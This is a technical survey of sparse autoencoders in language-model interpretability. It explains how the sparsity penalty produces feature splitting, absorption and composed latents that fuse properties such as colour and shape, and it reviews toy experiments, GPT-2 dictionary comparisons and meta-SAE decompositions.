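# Feature absorption and composed latents: when sparsity works against conceptual purity in sparse autoencoders

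## Why sparsity was expected to find concepts, and the first sign of trouble (to 2023)

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a long learned list. Researchers hope each component will stand for one thing a person could name, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain trained networks by breaking their computations into parts.

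A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately while using few components. Nothing in this objective refers to concepts, but researchers hoped that the description with the fewest active components would also be the one whose components represent concepts. Two findings from 2024 onward counted against this. One is feature absorption, in which the component for a general concept fails to activate on special cases that a more specific component already covers. The other is the composed latent, a single component that represents several properties at once. Both were surprising because people had reasons to expect sparsity to find concepts, and on simple data it does.

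### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Most of the individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to describe simply. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

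In this literature, a feature usually means a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". When several features are present at once, the activation vector is roughly the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on an image network in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the vector for a picture of an elephant to the vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the result was close to the vector for a picture containing both. Adding the raw pixels did not produce a similar match.

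A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more than 500 properties. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress a handful of artificial features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. Each feature was either inactive, with a value of zero, or active, with a random value between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were nearly always active represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When all five features were equally important and each was active only 5 percent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon.

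In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. If features are rarely active, neighbours are rarely active together, and the network can clip away the small errors. Superposition could explain the jumbled neurons, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular features also produce jumbled neurons if they sit at an angle to the neuron axes.

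Elhage and colleagues listed several ways to address superposition. One was to leave the network unchanged and look afterwards for its feature directions, which outnumber its dimensions. This problem was already known as sparse coding or dictionary learning.

### What sparse coding had already achieved

Sparse coding came out of research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions, angles and scales. They treated a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis images, and searched for the basis that minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading the weights over many basis images at once. They used photographs of ten natural scenes, and most of the 192 basis images became localised, oriented edges, much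 like those the cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of them unlike anything known cells respond to.

The algorithm had no edges built into it. The pair's sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), looked more closely at codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, the case that superposition requires.

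Direct tests with people also found that sparsity made the coordinates of word vectors easier to interpret. Klindt and colleagues review several studies that used the word intrusion test, in which a person has to pick out the one word that doesn't belong in a group whose other words all have a high value on the same coordinate. In a 2015 study, people were right 57 percent of the time on the raw vectors and 71 percent after sparse coding. An earlier study reported a rise from 46 to 92 percent on its interpretability task.

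Sparsity also seemed a reasonable assumption because any one sentence is about very few of the things a sentence could be about, so describing it should take only a few concepts. Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. Thousands of feature values generally can't be recovered from a few hundred numbers, because infinitely many combinations fit, but recovery becomes possible if only a few of the values are nonzero.

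### The autoencoder in full

Write x for an activation vector. The autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues has an encoder, which computes the activations f of the latents (its hidden units), and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. W holds the encoder weights, b holds one offset per latent, and c is a shared offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent contributes to the reconstruction when it fires. The columns together form the dictionary, and its width is the number of latents. Training minimises, on average over the data,

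‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations. The constant λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to reconstruction accuracy.

The decoder directions must all have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate (Dorrell, 2026, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*).

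The encoder and decoder have separate weights. The encoder has to detect a feature amid interference from similar ones, while the decoder has to reproduce its direction. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way.

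Ideally, the training loss would penalise L0, the number of latents active on an input, but a count does not change smoothly, so it provides no useful gradient. L1 does provide one, but *Jumping Ahead* (2024) explains that it penalises the size of activations as well as their number, which makes reconstruction worse. Two later designs control the count more directly. The TopK autoencoder, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own positive threshold, below which the latent stays off, and the version described in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) includes L0 itself in the loss.

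### Why the penalty picks out the true axes

Suppose two features have orthogonal directions u and v, each of length 1. A dictionary with latents u and v reconstructs every combination of them perfectly, and so does one rotated by 45 degrees, with latents (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Since both have the same reconstruction error, the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty. Suppose also that each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present and, for now, that activations can be negative.

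| Input | L1 cost with the true axes | L1 cost with the turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | 1 | 1.41 |
| v alone | 1 | 1.41 |
| u and v together | 2 | 1.41 |

(A ReLU autoencoder, which has no negative activations, needs a third latent for the turned version, pointing along (v − u)/√2. The costs stay the same.)

So the true axes have the lower sparsity penalty when the features usually fire alone, or more exactly, when inputs with one feature outnumber inputs with both by more than 1.41 to 1. If the features are independent and each is active on 5 percent of inputs, the ratio is 38 to 1. Independent features would each have to be active on more than roughly 59 percent of inputs for the turned axes to have the lower penalty. Olshausen and Field illustrated the same argument with a diagram, in which a vector along one axis has a lower penalty than a vector of equal length that two coefficients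 share.

The last row of the table matters for a dictionary with room for more latents, which can keep u and v and also add a latent along the diagonal for inputs where both occur. This extra latent, called a composed latent, lowers the L1 penalty on those inputs from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one, even though it corresponds to no new feature.

### Recovery in toy data, and the assumption behind it

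Tests on images with known components supported the main argument. Olshausen and Field generated images from single pixels that lit up independently, and their algorithm recovered the pixels. It also recovered gratings and overlapping, non-orthogonal wave patterns from images built out of them.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested the L1 autoencoder on artificial activation vectors soon after the superposition paper appeared. They drew twice as many random directions as dimensions and combined a few at a time to make each vector. To measure recovery, they averaged the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned decoder direction. Recovery was nearly complete for L1 coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3, and it remained high with up to eight times more latents than true directions. The researchers had half expected the autoencoder to reconstruct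 well but find the wrong directions, and they reported "slight surprise" at the result.

The result was good but narrow. Their score measures only directions, excluding surplus latents, and does not measure whether a latent fires on the right inputs. The results on a small language model also looked different enough from those on the toy data that the team called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

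The deeper limitation is that most of this early work used independent data or assumed independence. The pixels lit up independently, and so did the features in the basic experiments of Elhage and colleagues. Olshausen and Field also note that their penalty can be read as the negative logarithm of a prior belief about the coefficients, and that this reading assumes the coefficients are statistically independent. Conjecture's data was somewhat more realistic because it had random correlations between features, and the features were still recovered. But a random correlation only makes one feature more likely when another is present. The set-up didn't make any feature occur only when another was present, as "digit in a serial number" occurs only inside serial numbers.

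Dorrell's later analysis confirms that when features are sparse and independent, the true directions are a stable solution, whatever the angle between them. (Full recovery theorems, with their conditions, came in 2025 and 2026.) At the other extreme, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. Sometimes the network itself has already merged correlated features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network with room for only one of two correlated features a and b stored (a + b)/√2 and discarded the difference, so no method could have recovered the pair from its activations. Language has many cases between full independence and constant co-occurrence, and the early recovery results barely covered them.

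### Two tests of a pure latent

"Finding a concept" can mean two things, and the separate encoder and decoder let them come apart. Conceptual purity, as the term will serve here, requires both:

- the latent fires on all the inputs that have the concept, and on no others;
- its decoder direction carries that concept alone.

A latent can fire exactly when one concept is present and still have a decoder direction that mixes in another. Suppose v is present on 30 percent of the inputs that contain u, and no latent represents v. If a latent fires exactly when u is present, always with the same strength, the decoder direction that minimizes reconstruction error is proportional to u + 0.3v. Adding this direction to the network's activations to strengthen u therefore also strengthens v.

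Conversely, a latent may have u as its exact direction but stay off on a third of the inputs that contain u, because another latent represents u on those inputs. The first latent would still work for changing the network's behaviour, but it would miss those inputs if used to detect u.

Bricken and colleagues split the firing test further, into specificity (when the latent fires, the concept is there) and sensitivity (when the concept is there, the latent fires). Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98 percent of those on which it fired strongly. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The latent's sensitivity was weaker. In a random sample, it stayed off on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article,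 and another latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

The team cared more about specificity because they wanted to show that latents were free of the mix of unrelated concepts found in neurons. Gaps in sensitivity seemed minor, a result of related latents each covering part of a concept. A year later, other researchers found similar gaps in much larger models and named one of their causes "absorption".

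### Feature splitting

Hoagy Cunningham and others had already applied sparse autoencoders to a six-layer language model and found the latents much easier to interpret than neurons. The examples above come from an even smaller model, with a single layer and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of many widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion of these vectors. One of them rated the interpretability of latents and neurons blind, on a scale up to 14. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater had no guess about what the neuron represented.

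That gap was large and persuasive, but readable firing patterns turned out to be weaker evidence than they seemed. When the team ran a control on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the automated version of their firing test gave its latents a higher median score than the real model's, mainly because so many of them each fired on a single token, which is trivial to describe. The human ratings and the tests of effects on the model's output did favour the real model. Shi and colleagues cite a later and more awkward finding that autoencoders whose directions hardly move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

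Towards Monosemanticity found something odd when it compared dictionaries of different widths. Base64, which is common on the web, writes arbitrary computer data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such a string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and none of them covered everything. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third fired on strings that decode into ordinary readable text, though this pattern wasn't obvious at first. With 16,384 latents there were many more. The paper used the term feature splitting for this replacement of a general latent by several specific ones as the dictionary widens.

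The specific latents were meaningful. When a token in a base64 string is a single digit, the next token will not be a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The digit latent therefore supported digits as the next token far less than the letter latent did. But the wider dictionary has no latent for the general concept "base64", which a person listing concepts would keep, with "digit" and "letter" beneath it.

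A dictionary with a general base64 latent and a digit latent is less sparse than one with separate latents for letters and digits, because each digit in a base64 string activates two latents instead of one. The same reasoning applies to one of the study's wider dictionaries, which had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics. Bricken and colleagues borrowed older terms for the alternatives. A compositional code represents "the" and "physics" separately and combines them, while a local code has one unit for the pair. They noted that local codes are sparser and that their own L1 penalty might be pushing too far towards sparsity.

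They suspected that this was only part of the explanation. If the model stored "the" and "physics" separately, its prediction for the next word would be a sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually appears in physics. A dedicated direction for the pair allows a more precise prediction, so the model may really use local codes to some extent, in which case the split features would reflect how the model represents the text. Dorrell argued in 2026 that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so the splitting of base64 is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. If so, splitting does not show which kind of code the network uses. The predictive argument for local codes still stands, but it needs evidence from outside the dictionary.

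Widening the dictionary has no natural stopping point. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input. It is as sparse as a code can be, and it can reconstruct everything perfectly because it has a latent for practically every point in the space, but its latents capture no structure.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that there may be an idealised set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return as tight clusters of similar directions, and that a narrow dictionary gives a usable summary of this set. In that case, the dictionary's width mostly sets the resolution, and getting the number of features exactly right is not essential. But they also took seriously the possibility that some features form continuous families with no fixed number of members, and conceded that on some such theories, finding the "correct number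 of features" may not be a well-posed problem.

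## Latents that fuse several properties (2024 to 2025)

Bricken and colleagues had left open whether a latent for the word "the" in physics writing reflects how the network stores text or only how the autoencoder describes it. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Demian Till (2024) argued that the L1 penalty alone can produce such a latent, even if the network stores "the" and "physics" as two separate directions.

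Till's example has three features. Two are common and often occur together in fixed proportions, and the third is rare. An autoencoder with three latents could learn one latent per feature, or it could learn one for each common feature and one for the two together. The combined latent lets the autoencoder represent both common features with one active latent instead of two, but it leaves the rare feature without a latent. Reconstruction then gets worse whenever the rare feature appears, but if the feature is rare enough, the gain in sparsity outweighs the added reconstruction error.

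How rare a feature must be before a combined latent gives a lower loss than a separate one depends on λ, the weight of the penalty. For perpendicular features of strength 1 and λ = 0.3, a latent for the rare feature lowers the average loss by about 0.72 times that feature's frequency, while a latent for the pair lowers it by about 0.15 times the pair's frequency. The combined latent gives the lower loss once the pair is nearly five times as common as the rare feature, and frequencies in language differ by far more than that. A person who inspects the combined latent will find a sensible description for it, because nothing in the dictionary marks it as a combination.

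Till doubted two easy fixes. Lowering λ would bring the rare feature back, but a weaker penalty also does less to align latents with single features. Adding latents would make room for the rare feature, but if the two common features occur in varying proportions, the new latents may instead represent more combinations of them, one for each typical mixture.

On this account, the hundred-odd latents for "the" can exist without the network having special directions for them. If latents for "the" in physics, in mathematics and in other contexts together cover nearly every occurrence of the word, a general latent for "the" would be redundant. A wider dictionary has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology, and the result would look just like feature splitting.

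### What a blue square costs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate the incentive with an example of coloured shapes, which they credit to Lewis Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Every input shows one shape (circle, square or triangle) in one colour (red, green or blue). Suppose the network has six perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each colour and shape, and that colour and shape are always present at the same strength a. Two dictionaries then reconstruct every input perfectly.

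| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input (L0) | L1 cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and per shape | 6 | 2 | 2a |
| One latent per colour-shape pair | 9 | 1 | √2·a ≈ 1.41a |

The latent for blue squares has the direction (blue + square)/√2, and an activation of √2·a reproduces the input exactly. A one-layer encoder can compute that activation by adding the readings along "blue" and "square", subtracting the readings along the other colours and shapes, and dividing by √2. A blue circle gives a − a = 0 and a red circle gives a negative number, so the latent stays off for both.

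A dictionary can switch to pairs gradually. Suppose it has the six pure latents and room for one more. A latent for blue squares affects only those inputs, so it lowers the average loss by 0.59a times their frequency. That is about 0.18a if 30 percent of inputs are blue squares, and about 0.006a if only 1 percent are. When there are few spare latents, using them for the most frequent pairs lowers the loss most. Counting active latents ranks the pairs in the same order.

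The new latent improves sparsity only if the "blue" and "square" latents stay off when it fires. As Till noted, their encoders need negative weights to keep them off. For example, the encoder of the "blue" latent has to subtract the input's component along the "square" direction. This makes the old latents less pure, because the "blue" latent still has the right decoder direction but no longer fires on blue squares.

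The incentive to fuse two properties into one latent is weaker when their strengths differ. If blue has strength a and square has strength c, the pair latent alone leaves a squared error of (a − c)²/2. The incentive is also weaker when there are more properties to combine, because each pair is rarer. Representing ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 pure latents or 100 pair latents, and if all pairs are equally common, each pair latent is used on only 1 percent of inputs.

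The most important case is a property that occurs alone, such as blue without a shape. The nine pair latents cannot represent it, because each adds a shape and none can have a negative activation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the same point about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing by itself. The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" would then require no more vocabulary and be shorter to use.

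### A test with four features

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using about the smallest problem that could show the effect. Their data had four features in two sets, {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂}. Each input contained exactly one feature from each set, as an object might have one colour and one shape, and the four possible pairs were equally likely.

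They first trained a small network to compress the four feature values into two numbers and then restore them. The network put x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of one line and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. The team then trained autoencoders with four latents on the two-number activation vectors. In this plane, a pure latent points along one of the two lines, and a composed latent points diagonally between them.

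In one version of the data, the two features of an input always had the same strength, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The team trained five autoencoders with the same settings. All five learned mostly off-axis directions, and only one found a true feature. The team then tried five learning rates and five penalty weights, from 0.01 to 1, and found no setting that reliably avoided the problem.

In another version, the two strengths varied independently. The composed latents came out more cleanly, even though no fixed mixture describes all the inputs that contain a given pair. They were close to perfect diagonals almost everywhere on the grid. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found pure latents, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with composed ones.

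The team also tried Till's proposed remedy, a penalty on similarity between decoder directions, but it did not help. The four diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the four true directions, so a penalty on angles is the same for both sets. When the team penalised absolute cosine similarity, two latents sometimes collapsed onto one direction and stayed there. To separate them, training would have had to rotate one through a position at 45 degrees to its neighbours, where its summed similarity to the other latents rises from 1 to about 2.1.

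Till's proposal did somewhat better on a real network. A reader of Till's post tried a similar penalty on a one-layer language model, using 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. The reader did not check whether the latents had become purer.

#### Which features were the true ones?

In a comment on the post by Anders and colleagues, a reader named Ali objected that the autoencoders had not failed, since they found four directions in two opposite pairs. The autoencoders received only points in a plane, and any pair of perpendicular axes describes a plane equally well, so the data did not identify which axes the experimenters had in mind.

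Another reader, Lawrence, thought the problem was worse than that, because the data favour the diagonals. When both features have the same strength, every point lies on a diagonal, where one diagonal latent incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two pure ones, just as with blue squares. Lawrence pointed out that the same reasoning leads people to expect the L1 penalty to find true features.

The variance is the same in every direction in both versions of the data, so principal component analysis would not single out the diagonals, although Lawrence called them the data's principal components. The L1 argument for the diagonals still holds, because they lower the average L1 penalty by 29 percent when strengths are equal, but by only about 6 percent when strengths are independent. In the independent case, most inputs still need two active latents, so the composed dictionary is hardly sparser by L0.

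Anders accepted the criticism that the real features of the equal-strength data were not the ones the team had intended, so the autoencoders had not really learned composed features. Anders wished the post had gone straight to the independent strengths, and concluded that two sets with one active feature each were not the best way to study the question. But Anders did not agree that a rotated set of directions would be harmless in a language model. If a dictionary has separate latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C, it is unclear how anyone would recover "the" from them.

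The team had partly anticipated the objection by testing a variant in which 75 percent of inputs contained only one feature. Most of the points therefore lay along the true directions, so these could be identified from the data. More autoencoders found the true features in this variant, but no learning rate or penalty weight made them do so reliably. The team presents this as a sign of how persistent composed latents are.

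The arithmetic suggests instead that an autoencoder that learned the diagonals in this variant had failed to minimise its own loss. Inputs with one feature outnumber inputs with two by three to one. For features of equal strength, the true axes give a lower L1 penalty than the diagonals once that ratio exceeds 1.41 to 1. With independent strengths and perfect reconstruction, the average L1 penalty is about 0.63 on the true axes and 0.77 on the diagonals.

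Till had noticed a similar failure in the equal-strength runs, where the best solution points exactly along the diagonals but few runs got close to it. Till suspected that a model this small gets stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change improves. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary tests.

So the experiment supports Till's argument less than the paper's title suggests. Composed latents had the lower loss only in data that gave no reason to call the other directions the true ones. The experiment also lacked the conditions Till's argument relies on, because its four features were equally common and the dictionary had no spare latents. Anders and colleagues expected true features to be favored in larger sets, where each pair is rare. That fits Conjecture's earlier success with many randomly correlated features. They left open what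 happens when two features nearly always occur together.

### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Language models have no answer key, so Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries with one another. Their question was whether a sparse autoencoder can find what they call canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders of increasing width on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, all with the same penalty weight. Five of the eight show the trend:

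| Latents | Average L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

As the dictionary grows from 3,072 latents, the error falls by 40 percent while the number of active latents hardly changes, so each active latent must carry more information. Some of the added latents could represent things that the narrow dictionaries missed, and others could combine features that those dictionaries already represented.

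The team told these apart with a method called stitching. They took one latent from a wider dictionary, with its encoder and decoder, and added its contribution to the output of a narrower one. If the error fell, the latent supplied information that the narrow dictionary lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If the error rose, the narrow dictionary already covered that information, so adding the latent counted it twice, and they called it a reconstruction latent.

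Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the team sorted latents by the highest cosine similarity between their decoder direction and any in the narrower dictionary. For GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those with a higher similarity tended to raise it.

By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary were novel compared with the narrowest, which had 768 latents. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), an earlier account of the experiments, reports that adding all 657 to the narrowest dictionary cut its error by almost 10 percent. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the narrowest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent fired, the narrowest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

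Till had worried that an autoencoder might miss some features entirely, and narrow dictionaries clearly do. The result doesn't show that latents for combinations displaced those features, because a dictionary with 768 latents would have to omit some features anyway.

The reconstruction latents are more relevant to composition. The team linked latents in the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded 0.7, then swapped each linked group as a whole. In ordinary feature splitting, one latent in the narrow dictionary links to several in the wide one. For instance, a latent for weekdays in the 768-latent dictionary is replaced by latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent dictionary. But some latents in wider dictionaries linked to several latents in the narrow one, as a latent for blue squares would link to both "blue" and "square".

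Replacing a narrow group with its wide counterpart nearly always lowered L0 and usually raised the error slightly. This would happen if the wide latents mainly repackaged known information so that fewer latents activate at once.

An experiment in the earlier post supports the same conclusion. The team collected only the novel latents from SAEs of successive widths, retrained the decoder, and called the result Frankenstein's SAE. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per input, while an ordinary SAE with 12,288 had 44. Leaving out the latents that repackage information more than doubled the number active per input. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have more active latents and a lower error.

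Random variation between training runs could instead explain all these differences. To check, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width and found that 94 percent of latents had a match above 0.7. In these GPT-2 dictionaries, at least, width mattered much more than the training run.

The threshold of 0.7 is a weaker point. The earlier post calls it somewhat arbitrary and notes that it is close to 1/√2, or 0.707. That is the exact similarity between a latent for blue squares and a pure latent for blue. A latent that fuses two perpendicular features equally barely counts as a reconstruction latent, and one that fuses three has a similarity of about 0.58 to each and would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. The right threshold also varies between models. For two published autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the team had to lower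 it to 0.4.

### Taking a latent apart

If a latent combines several properties, its decoder direction should be a sum of simpler directions. Leask and colleagues looked for these simpler directions with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another. The meta-SAE breaks each decoder direction into a few "meta-latents".

The meta-SAE was trained on 49,152 vectors, one for each latent in the GPT-2 dictionary. It had only 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per vector on average, so each meta-latent had to represent something that many latents share.

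Their best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

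To test the decompositions on a larger scale, the team had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each latent and meta-latent. They then gave the model the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 randomly selected latents, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

That is a fairly easy test. The four wrong options came from random latents, so a general sense of the topic would often be enough to pick the right one. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description from the latents on which that meta-latent was active, including those in the test. The score shows that meta-latents have recognisable meanings, but it can't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from them.

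A comparison with narrower dictionaries gives stronger support. Many meta-latents closely matched latents in an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents, trained directly on the network's activations. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with their nearest matches from a dictionary of similar size and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Much of the wide dictionary can therefore be written as sparse sums of latents that a narrow dictionary finds independently.

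Composed latents may also make a dictionary harder to use. Leask and colleagues ran a test that switches off the latents most relevant to one class of text and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Scores generally fell as dictionaries widened, though not at every step. Fused latents would cause this, since removing one also removes information that another class's classifier uses. But the test switches off at most 50 latents, so a wide dictionary that spreads a concept over hundreds of latents would score worse even if each were pure.

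Single latents from wider dictionaries were better classifiers on some datasets but not on others. No single width gave a complete set of units that cannot be broken down, so the team recommended choosing the width to suit the task.

### Is a latent that breaks down a mistake?

Leask and colleagues attribute the composed latents to the sparsity penalty. Their decompositions are consistent with that explanation, but also with a network that has a separate direction for Einstein, close to the directions for related things. "German", "scientist" and "famous" describe Max Planck equally well, so a network that continues sentences about the two men differently must have something else in its activations that distinguishes them. The blue square example is simpler because colour and shape fully describe each square.

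That additional information could be in the part of the decoder direction that the meta-SAE fails to reconstruct, since the meta-SAE explains only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. But with 2,304 meta-latents used about four at a time, it would leave a considerable part unexplained even if Einstein had no direction of his own, so the size of that part doesn't show whether he has one.

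A meta-SAE has the same weakness as the original SAE because it also limits the number of active latents, so Till's argument applies to both. If "German" and "scientist" often appear together in the decoder directions, a single meta-latent for German scientists uses one active unit instead of two. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods identify neither the canonical units nor the right dictionary size.

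Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the method from a diagnostic tool into part of training. Two autoencoders train in alternation, an ordinary one on the activations of GPT-2 Large and a meta-SAE on the ordinary one's decoder directions. Training penalizes the ordinary autoencoder for every latent whose direction the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. If composed latents were mostly a distortion, this penalty should remove them without making the autoencoder much worse.

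At the best setting, the average correlation between the firing of latents fell by 7.5 percent, and the score on an automated interpretability test, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248. But the reconstruction error increased by 9.3 percent. Substituting the reconstruction for the real activations raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the ordinary autoencoder.

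Under the strongest penalty, the error increased by 13 to 20 percent, and the correlations rose instead of falling. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. Levinson also grants that devoting a latent to Einstein may be worthwhile.

In that study's examples of success, the method separated word senses. One latent had fired on "too" in the sense of either "excessively" or "also", and after joint training each sense had its own latent. The method also separated baked cookies from browser cookies. The original latents fired on either meaning, whereas a latent for blue squares requires both properties at once. Separating word senses is useful, but it is weak evidence that the method breaks up conjunctions.

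#### The number of active latents

Peng and colleagues assume that a network's representations are sums of a few "atomic" features, and they call latents that mix several of these features "molecules". In their theory, molecules appear when a sparse autoencoder has too few latents or allows too few to be active at once. If both limits are raised enough, the molecules should separate into atoms.

Researchers trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every wider one. One latent in that dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise, among other things. The widest dictionary had separate latents for these.

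This seems to be the opposite of what Leask and colleagues found, but the two teams widened their dictionaries under different conditions. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the number of latents active on each input stayed at about 43 as the width grew from 3,072 to 98,304. Peng and colleagues raised the number of latents allowed to be active from 32 in their narrower dictionaries to 128 in the two widest. When each input can use only 43 latents, an extra latent is most useful if it covers two properties. With 128 available, there is less reason to fuse them.

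Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, likewise find that autoencoders mix correlated features when L0 is too low or too high. On this view, the strength of the sparsity penalty matters more than its presence, and a wide dictionary won't necessarily fill up with latents that combine features.

The evidence for stable atoms also has a gap. Peng and colleagues, too, count two directions as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, so a "blue" latent in a narrow dictionary could match a "blue square" latent in a wide one. Their comparison of when latents fire is less exposed to this problem, and it still finds that about 60 percent of latents persist in one model and 66 percent in the other. Their main theorem requires every pair of features to occur apart reasonably often, so the theory cannot separate two features that always occur together either.

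#### Evidence from outside the dictionary

Till's "true features" and the canonical units of Leask and colleagues both presuppose that activations have one correct breakdown into directions. Smith considers the weak claim, that networks represent some features as directions, well supported, and the strong claim, that they represent all features this way, much more speculative. Finding many meaningful directions is not strong evidence that everything in the network breaks down that way.

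How a network uses information is a better guide to its units than sparsity is. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a hypothetical network that names objects. One layer represents whether an object is red or blue and whether it is a cube or an egg, and the next layer uses both properties to select a word. Colour and shape are sensible units for the first layer because the next layer reads them separately, even if a sparse autoencoder would fuse them to use one fewer active latent.

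*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes one way to test how latents jointly affect a network's output. The method removes the contributions of different subsets of latents, keeps the rest of the activation vector fixed and measures how the output changes. If removing two latents together has the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone, their contributions combine additively. This can't be determined from the decoder, which only adds directions, because later layers may respond to the sum in ways that make one contribution strengthen or cancel another.

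A joint effect on the output is not enough to justify a joint latent. In the imagined network, colour and shape have separate directions, but they would still affect the word jointly because the next layer combines them.

A more direct check uses the activation vectors of four inputs that differ only in colour and shape. If the layer simply adds directions, then

blue square − blue circle − red square + red circle = 0

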